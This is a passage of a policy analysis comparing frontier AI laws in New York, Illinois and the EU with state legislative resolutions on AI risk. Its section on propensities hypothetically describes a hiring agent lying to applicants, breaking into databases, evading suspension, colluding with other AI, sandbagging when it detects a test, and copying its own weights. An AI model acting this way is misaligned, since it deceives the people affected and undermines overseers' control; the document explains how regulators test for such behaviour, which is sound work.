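The law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it happened. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and pay the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. This requirement looks a little like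 a licence, though a company can file without showing that its model is safe.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement from the bill's supporters, presents the new office as a major improvement on California's law. That seems right, mostly because the office can make rules. The law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and gives information after an incident as an example. The office might also be able to ask for reports of near misses, though developers would probably argue that it cannot use regulation to restore a requirement the legislature removed.

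| | California SB 53 | New York, as passed | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | Same as California | Same as California |
| Reportable without harm | Deception of the developer | Several kinds, including theft of weights | Deception of the developer | Deception of the developer |
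| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None listed | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
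| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois, the third state to adopt these definitions, restored the audit requirement that California and New York had removed from their bills. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), call it the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification.

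The Illinois law takes effect in stages. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the general effective date and 2028 as the start of some duties, including the audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a frontier AI framework also begins in 2028. During 2027, Illinois will require incident reports, transparency reports and company filings, and it will protect whistleblowers much as California does.

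The auditor must have relevant expertise, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since someone trying to steal a developer's secrets might target an auditor's laptop. But strict limits on notes could also make it hard for the auditor to support a critical finding.

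The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the law that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements where appropriate. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

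The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. Illinois has no equivalent of the three-yearly review in Australian financial regulation, which assesses whether the framework itself is adequate. An auditor might recommend a better framework, but the recommendations that the law provides for are about compliance, and the developer does not have to accept them.

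The audit does not directly cover whether a developer has reported every incident it should, because the reporting requirement is in a different part of the law. An auditor could still check this indirectly, because the developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that framework. The drafters may have intended the audit to go further, since Illinois will accept a federal regime as a substitute only if that regime's audits cover both risk assessments and incident reporting.

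In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor under the Illinois law could read the company's internal tests and judge whether they supported its claim about autonomy, which The Midas Project could not do. But the auditor would be working for the company and would still have to decide what the ambiguous sentence in its framework meant.

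## The EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose models

Developers covered by the three state laws also have duties under the EU AI Act if they offer their models in Europe. These duties come from a second set of categories, which the EU added because intended purpose is a poor way to sort general-purpose models. The model behind the hiring agent might also write software, tutor children and answer chemistry questions, and its developer may never have heard of the staffing agency. The agency can take responsibility for its recruitment tool, but it can't realistically test whether the underlying model could help somebody make a nerve agent. A flaw in that model would also affect many other products.

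All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with *systemic risk* have further duties.

### How a model qualifies

An annotated copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must:

- be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models
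- have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
- be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from a model to the products that use it

The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A model that could swing elections through personalised persuasion might therefore qualify even if it endangered no one's life. SB 53 would not count that as a catastrophic risk. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, this means a model could stop qualifying when its rivals improve, even if it is no safer than before.

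The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which are legally presumed if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could fall under the EU rules but none of the three state laws. A California developer above the threshold cannot escape the law by arguing that its model is harmless. In the EU, the amount of computing is only evidence of capability, and a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines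 on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly addresses Newsom's objection that small models might be as dangerous as large ones. The criteria it considers, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include a model's number of parameters and the quality or size of its training data. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a small program that only designs proteins would probably stay outside the rules, even if the proteins were dangerous.

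The Commission can also change the threshold, and it may need to. The EU's code of practice for these models was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Its drafters warned in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the 10^25 threshold might soon become unsuitable. The official text from July 2026 still uses that figure.

### The four duties in Article 55

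Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

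The duty to evaluate follows fairly directly from the definition, because sorting models by capability requires somebody to measure it. But the article specifies no test, sets no deadline in days and does not define an acceptable level of risk. Most of the practical detail is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. The code is voluntary, and only its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk.

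### From identifying a risk to accepting it

A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, much as SB 53 requires, and run lighter tests at chosen points during development. Before release it must go through a full assessment, which always covers four "specified" risks:

- **Weapons:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to build.
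- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

SB 53 has a rough counterpart to each of these except manipulation.

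The company must then search for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's suggestions include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. A risk found this way counts only if the company judges that it meets the Act's definition. A company could argue that discrimination does not meet it, because much simpler software can also be biased against older applicants, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

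For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluates the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable *risk tiers*, at least one of which the model has not reached, and explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model. The Code does not set the tiers, so like the Act it has no numerical limit on risk. But under the Code, unlike SB 53, a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable agrees to stop developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

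By the time of release, the company normally gives the AI Office a *Model Report* with its reasons for releasing the model, its evaluation results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company may redact this material only where national security law requires it. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a regulator would therefore start with much more evidence than The Midas Project had.

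### When outside evaluators can stay away

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

A company can go without these evaluators in two cases. The first is when it looks for qualified evaluators early on, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are few competent evaluators, but a company might also fail to find one because it offers unattractive terms.

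The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also have no reason to foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must not know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It is therefore possible that no outsider has tested either model under the Code.

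After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest protections, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Signatories may not punish evaluators who follow their disclosure rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deadlines for incident reports

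The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

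A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

Most of these categories match those for high-risk systems in Article 73, but the five-day category is new. Unlike developers under SB 53, signatories must therefore report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. A company that has not signed could still rely on the Act's narrower definition of a serious incident, because the Commission's broader guidelines are not binding.

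The Commission has also published a template for these reports. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, providers must describe the harm and its victims, the events that led to it, the model's role and the company's response, and later add an analysis of the root cause. They must also include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. The firm notes that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

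A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. But if it materially undermines the company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company must update its Model Report and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can therefore learn of a danger before anyone is hurt, although the company judges whether the near miss was serious enough to require an update.

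### What a model tends to do

An appendix to the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as hacking, long-term planning and evading human oversight, and ten are *propensities*, or things a model tends to do. The distinction matters for alignment because two models may be equally able to deceive their developer while only one tends to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as requiring providers to look beyond capabilities.

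Three of the ten propensities are hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. These often occur when a model is pursuing its assigned task but doing it badly. The other seven are closer to alignment failures. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations of propensities as well as capabilities, and mentions methods such as simulations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). It does not assign a test to each propensity, so the tests below are examples that would fit.

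| Propensity | How the hiring agent might show it | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | It invites unqualified people because they are likely to accept | Set tasks in which a high score and the requested result come apart |
| Misalignment with human values | It searches applicants' medical histories to predict sick leave | Set tasks that are easier to finish by violating somebody's rights |
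| Using capabilities in harmful ways | It falsely tells applicants that a job is almost filled | Simulate conversations in which lying would help, and compare the model's statements with the facts it had |
| Lawlessness | It breaks into a rival's database | Simulate a task whose quickest solution is a crime |
| Harmful goal-pursuit, resistance to new goals, or power-seeking | It opens a second account and keeps working after its suspension | Change its goal or order a shutdown midway, and check whether it obeys or has acquired access it did not need |
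| Collusion with other AI | It agrees with an applicant's AI agent to exchange a high ranking for a quick acceptance | Have one model supervise another, plant violations, and see whether it reports them |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI | It and another client's agent flood the same candidates with competing offers | Run several agents that need the same limited resource |

Intent and values can conflict. If the agency told the agent to search medical histories, an agent that obeyed would follow its user's intent but disregard applicants' rights. The Code's definition of lawlessness resembles the clauses in SB 1047 and SB 53 that cover a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. But the Code's definition is broader: acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests. The Code also sets no casualty threshold.

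Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. Breaking into a simulated power grid once shows that a model can do it, but a model that obeys a hundred shutdown orders may still resist the next one, when the circumstances differ or when it no longer detects that it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and evaluators must use techniques that minimise this risk. One listed method is to study *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. Researchers can use them to check a test, because a test that misses a planted flaw is unlikely to find a natural one.

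Companies must also use open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, which partly fills a gap that Schnitzer and colleagues found in the requirements for high-risk systems. Companies must tell the AI Office how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the requests it should refuse. Evaluators can then compare the model's actual behaviour with this description.

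However, propensities have less influence on the decision to release a model than the appendix suggests. Companies must define risk tiers by capabilities and "may" add propensities. For the four specified risks, they cannot replace the tiers with another kind of criterion. Suppose a developer's tiers for loss of control depend only on how long a model can work unsupervised. A model that hides its mistakes would then be in the same tier as an equally capable one that admits them. The developer must still consider all its test results before accepting the risk, so the dishonest model should not pass automatically. But the Code specifies much less about how evidence of dishonesty should change the decision.

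The cybersecurity rules treat a misaligned model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and call for measures such as isolated computing environments to prevent it from copying its own weights. Companies must also check training data for signs of tampering. Companies are exempt from all these security rules if a more capable model is already publicly available for download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but a weaker model might still sabotage its developer's work.

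### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. The technology publication TechInformed reported that Meta thought the Code too restrictive, that xAI called the rest of the Code "overreach", and that no Chinese companies were on the early list of signatories.

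Companies that have not signed the code of practice still have to comply with Article 55. Until an official European standard is available, they must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Meta, for instance, could submit its own safety framework and evaluations, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they were good enough. Signing mainly reduces uncertainty and is not conclusive proof of compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

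### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

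The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request or blocking an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. By early August, the Commission was also in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about cyber incidents involving their models.

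The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office also accepts complaints from companies that build on general-purpose models (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The staffing agency could use this channel if it thought its supplier had neglected its duties. Employees can use a separate whistleblower tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

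Staffing may limit what the Office can do with these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI wanted the staff to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Models released before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

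### Models not yet on the market

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or go into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from these two provisions that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, a developer could train a model far above the threshold and experiment with it for a year before Article 55 applied.

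Good arguments support a broader reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", release or use. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that they will meet it, which may happen during training. The Code's signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. These arguments are not decisive, because a company could assess the risks of development when it releases the model, and signing the Code is voluntary.

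The dispute matters most for internal use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats a model as on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. It exempts models used for some purely internal processes, but not models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions internal processes that are essential to a product for others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

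If an unreleased model writes and maintains the software behind a developer's public chatbot in Europe, the developer may already have duties under Article 55. The argument for such duties is much weaker if the model only helps researchers in San Francisco design its successor, because that use looks like research and has little connection to the EU market. The Commission's position on internal use also rests on the Act's preamble, which cannot override its articles, so the Court of Justice might reject that position. SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty because it explicitly requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

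## State legislative resolutions on AI risk

State legislatures have also addressed AI risk in resolutions, which express an opinion or make a request but impose no duties on companies. Some describe far greater dangers than the frontier laws do. In a 2018 resolution, seven years before SB 53, California's legislature endorsed a text that covers existential risk, self-improving AI and superintelligence.

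### How a resolution differs from a statute

A bill normally needs both chambers' votes and the governor's signature to become a statute. A resolution needs only the legislators' votes, from one chamber for a simple resolution and from both for a concurrent or joint one. For example, Local News Matters' *California Legislature adopts AI drafted resolution on regulating leveraging AI use* (2023) notes that SCR 17, a California resolution on AI and civil rights, did not require the governor's signature. Some resolutions have binding purposes, such as proposing constitutional amendments, but the ones on AI only state views or make requests.

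Most resolutions have two parts. The recitals, which begin with "Whereas", give the reasons. The resolving clauses state the legislature's position or request, and usually list who should get a copy. Describing a danger in the recitals has no effect unless a resolving clause addresses it, and even then the resolution can only request action. Statutes may also contain statements like those in recitals. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* quotes a passage in SB 1047 about AI that is "not properly subject to human controls", but that bill also required tests, audits and a way to shut models down.

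Legislators can easily include a risk in a resolution's recitals. SB 53's drafters had to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe, what may cause them and which companies to cover. In a resolution, legislators can refer to "existential risks" without settling any of these questions, and companies have little reason to object.

Some tallies of state AI laws also count resolutions. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* includes a New Jersey resolution as an example of enacted AI legislation. The summary of *California SJR 6* (2019) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, says the resolution "requires" Congress and the president to act. A second editor has not yet reviewed that summary. A state legislature cannot require them to act, and the resolution itself uses the verb "urges".

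### California's resolutions on advanced AI

In January 2017, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. ACR 215, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces all of them in its recitals. One principle calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Another would put AI that improves or copies itself under "strict safety and control measures", and a third would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The value alignment principle concerns whether a system's goals match human values, so it comes closer to describing an alignment failure than a statute that defines risk by deaths or damage does.

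The legislature then "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values and sends copies to the resolution's author, Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. It does not ask anyone to design or even study the strict control measures. Of all the resolutions, this one describes risk most broadly, but it is among those that request the least.

The Senate vote was unanimous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The vote is little evidence of how seriously senators took existential risk, because they risked nothing by voting yes. A nearly identical resolution in 2023, ACR 96, passed the Assembly 74 to 0 on the consent calendar, a list for uncontroversial measures, and then died in the Senate. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) reproduces the Assembly committee's analysis, which lists no registered supporters or opponents. The committee also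 wrote that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" that AI executives had warned about that May, even though its analysis quotes the principle on existential risks in full a few paragraphs earlier.

AJR 6, a resolution that Assemblyman Bill Essayli introduced in May 2023, would have urged the US government to impose, as a safeguard, an immediate moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its recitals, mostly copied from an open letter that Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed that March, include the question of whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Essayli said in his office's *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023) that the pause would allow time to develop "necessary safeguards".

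AJR 6, a California resolution, called for a moratorium on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. No AI law in California, New York or Illinois goes that far. The resolution did not explain how to tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4, or under what law the government could stop its training. The frontier laws address the first problem with a computing threshold. AJR 6 went to the Assembly's privacy committee on May 11, 2023 and got no further (CalMatters, 2023).

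AJR 6 is easy to confuse with SJR 6, a resolution by Senator Chang that California adopted in 2019. SJR 6 cites a growing gap between technology and regulation, and a survey in which nearly half of the experts expected machines to displace large numbers of workers. The legislature used it to ask the president and Congress for an advisory committee and a comprehensive AI policy. The resolution does not mention losing control of AI.

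### Loss of control and discrimination in other states

The Hawaii Legislature considered *SCR179 HD1* (2023), a resolution that discloses that an AI program wrote its recitals. It covers job losses, biased hiring algorithms and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It calls unintended consequences "perhaps the most significant danger", because powerful and autonomous machines become harder to predict and might cause accidents or start conflicts. Its main request is that Congress "begin a discussion". It also suggests considering simple safety guidelines such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules of robotics, although many of Asimov's stories are about how those rules fail.

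The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly Resolution No. 158* (2024) asked for much more specific measures and addressed companies directly. As introduced, it urged AI developers to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish them for criticism about risks. It also asked for a legal "safe harbor" that would protect outside researchers from lawsuits when they test models in good faith, and a technical one that would stop companies from closing their accounts. The technical protection matters because a researcher who asks a chatbot for hate speech to see whether it refuses may look just like a user who wants hate speech.

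These requests could help bring alignment failures to light, but companies could ignore them without penalty. The recitals mention only inequality and misinformation as examples of risk. "Loss of control" appears in the sponsors' explanatory statement, which is not part of what the Assembly resolved. The Assembly adopted the resolution 74 to 0 on January 30, 2025, after committee amendments, according to Plural Policy's *AR 158* (2024).

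A second, narrower resolution from the Hawaii Legislature, *House Concurrent Resolution* (2026), asked the state's civil rights commission to examine whether existing anti-discrimination laws apply to automated decisions in areas such as employment. The commission enforces those laws, so it could have done the work without a new statute. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the resolution as dead since May 8.

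### Resolutions about who should regulate AI

Starting in late 2025, several resolutions responded to the federal effort to override state AI laws. Their recitals mention risks mainly as reasons states should keep their power to legislate.

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Resolution No. 425* (2026) lists many AI risks: threats to civil liberties, discrimination, job displacement, cybercrime, misinformation, environmental harm, theft of intellectual property, and opaque decisions about hiring, housing and health care. It also refers to "systemic harm" without defining it. The resolution asks Congress to drop any moratorium on state AI rules, and asks the president and Justice Department to stop threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. It does not ask anyone to reduce the listed risks. FastDemocracy's *HR 425* (2026) reports that the resolution came out of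 committee on April 29, 2026, and records no vote by the full House.

Ohio has two nearly identical resolutions, one in each chamber. The Ohio General Assembly's *S. C. R. No. 14*, by Senator Blessing, and *H. C. R. No. 31*, by Representative Cockley, mention only "emerging harms" and criticize a moratorium as putting profits before health and safety. Both would condemn a moratorium "in all of its iterations". The legislature's tracking pages for *Senate Concurrent Resolution 14* and *House Concurrent Resolution 31* show each still in its first committee. One recital, that Congress has no plan to regulate AI, is outdated because congressional drafts have since appeared.

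The Kansas Legislature's *House Resolution No. 6023* (2026) comes closer to requesting a safeguard. It opposes federal preemption in ten areas, including deepfakes in elections, police surveillance and discrimination in housing. It says Congress should instead set a "strong federal floor" of protections that states could exceed, but doesn't specify what those protections should be.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) writes model texts for state legislators to copy. Its *Resolution in Support of Free Market Solutions and Enforcement of Existing Regulations* is mostly about the danger of regulation. It warns of "hysterical and misguided responses" from regulators and rejects attempts by any level of government to ban AI or significantly curtail its progress. It also calls for any federal rules to come from Congress, not agencies. Its one request that would protect people from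 AI is that regulators enforce existing anti-discrimination and other laws against regulated entities that use it. That request assumes existing laws fit automated decisions, a question the 2026 Hawaii resolution called for the state's civil rights commission to examine.

| Resolution | Main risk | Addressed to | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California ACR 215 (2018) | Includes existential risk and superintelligence | Nobody outside the legislature | None; supports the principles | Adopted |
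| California SJR 6 (2019) | Job displacement | President and Congress | Advisory committee and AI policy | Adopted |
| California AJR 6 (2023) | Loss of control | US government | Six-month training moratorium | Failed in committee |
| Hawaii SCR 179 (2023) | Unpredictable autonomous AI | Congress | Begin a discussion | Reached the House |
| New Jersey AR 158 (2024) | Inequality and misinformation | AI companies | Protect whistleblowers and testers | Adopted |
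| Pennsylvania HR 425 (2026) | Many, from bias to cybercrime | Congress, president, Justice Department | No moratorium on state laws | Out of committee |
| Ohio SCR 14 and HCR 31 | "Emerging harms" | Congress | No moratorium on state laws | In committee |
| ALEC model text | Overregulation | Any legislature that adopts it | No bans; enforce existing law | A template |

### Whether resolutions prepare later statutes

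A resolution might still matter if it led to a statute, by giving legislators a definition to reuse or committing its sponsor to a bill. California is the best place to look for this effect because it has adopted resolutions on AI and passed a law on frontier AI.

The resolutions have only a weak connection to SB 53. Senator Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, while Kiley and Essayli wrote the resolutions on existential risk and loss of control. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors in a legislature of 120 members, so finding a later bill's supporters among them would prove little. None of the resolutions supplied a definition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading human control but does not mention superintelligence or self-improvement.

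AJR 6 is the resolution closest in substance to SB 1047. Its recitals call for independent audits and the tracking of large pools of computing power, and a year later SB 1047 included annual audits and checks on customers of large computing clusters. But both ideas were already in the open letter that AJR 6 copied, so SB 1047's drafters could have found them without the failed resolution. They also left out the moratorium, which was the only thing AJR 6 actually requested.

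In SCR 17, a 2023 civil rights resolution, California lawmakers commit to "examining and implementing" five principles from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The principles cover safe systems, discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The sponsor, Senator Bill Dodd, had ChatGPT write the resolution. Dodd also proposed SB 313 that year, which would have created a state office to guide agencies' use of automated systems and minimise bias, but the bill stalled in committee.

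Dodd's SB 896 became law in 2024. When state agencies use generative AI to communicate with people about services and benefits, the law requires them to disclose this and explain how to reach a human employee. It has the same sponsor as the resolution and reflects two of the five principles. The resolution may have helped, though Dodd could have taken the same ideas directly from the White House document. According to the California State Assembly (2023), that document contained no statutory text, so he could not have copied the law's wording from it.

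Congress also created the national AI advisory committee that California had requested in SJR 6, through a law that took effect in January 2021. But members of Congress had proposed such a committee in 2017, well before California's request.

Elsewhere, legislation often comes before the resolution or warning. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included whistleblower protections, before New Jersey had a resolution on such protections. New Jersey senators repeated their request in 2026 in another resolution, not a bill, as LegiScan's *NJ SR52* (2026) shows. Pennsylvania's resolution cites the state's existing laws on deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and defends the state's power to pass more. The lead sponsors of the three frontier laws also wrote those laws before they warned about models "going rogue" in September 2026, in the New York State Assembly's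 *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

A resolution can prepare for a statute more directly by assigning someone to write it. The New Mexico Legislature's *House Joint Memorial 9* (2025), a type of resolution, asked for a special committee to study AI between sessions and develop bills on AI and data privacy. Such a committee would have to decide on the definitions and duties that the other resolutions could leave open.

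## Whether the risk category predicts the required safeguard

Unlike resolutions, statutes attach duties to the risks they name. Comparing statutes can therefore show whether laws that address the same kind of risk require the same safeguards.

### Ten sets of rules and seven safeguards

The table has one row for each set of rules that binds companies or would have bound them if a governor had not vetoed or rewritten it. The EU AI Act has two rows, one for the uses listed in Annex III and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

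"Yes" means the text requires the safeguard from the main companies it covers, even if it allows exceptions. "Partly" means only some systems need the safeguard, the text requires something weaker, or the company's own plan determines what it has to do. Voluntary codes don't count. A pre-use assessment is a written account of a system's risks that is due before release or first use. Public disclosure means publishing something about those risks or the protections against them. Human review means a person looks again at a decision about an individual.

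| Instrument | Kind of risk | Pre-use assessment | Model evaluation | Outside audit | Incident report to government | Public disclosure | Notice to affected people | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | Use | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Discrimination | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Automated decisions | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
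| New York City Local Law 144 | Discrimination | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Catastrophe | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophe | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
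| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Model capability | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Model evaluation under SB 53 was hard to code because the law does not directly order anybody to test a model. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and must then follow it. Such a framework would be hard to write without mentioning tests, and a developer that promises a test has to run it. But a developer could instead promise to rely on its experts' judgement, and California has no standard for rejecting that. "Partly" seems the fairest answer, but the number of rows that require evaluations depends heavily on how "partly" is counted. If every "partly" in the evaluation column became a "yes", nine of the ten rows would require them, and if every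 one became a "no", only four would.

### Comparing across kinds of risk

All four laws in the table about decisions require notice to the people affected, and none of the six sets of rules about catastrophes or model capabilities does. The reason is practical, since a staffing agency has the name and email address of anyone its hiring agent rejects, while a developer worried about a future pathogen attack can't identify the people the attack might kill.

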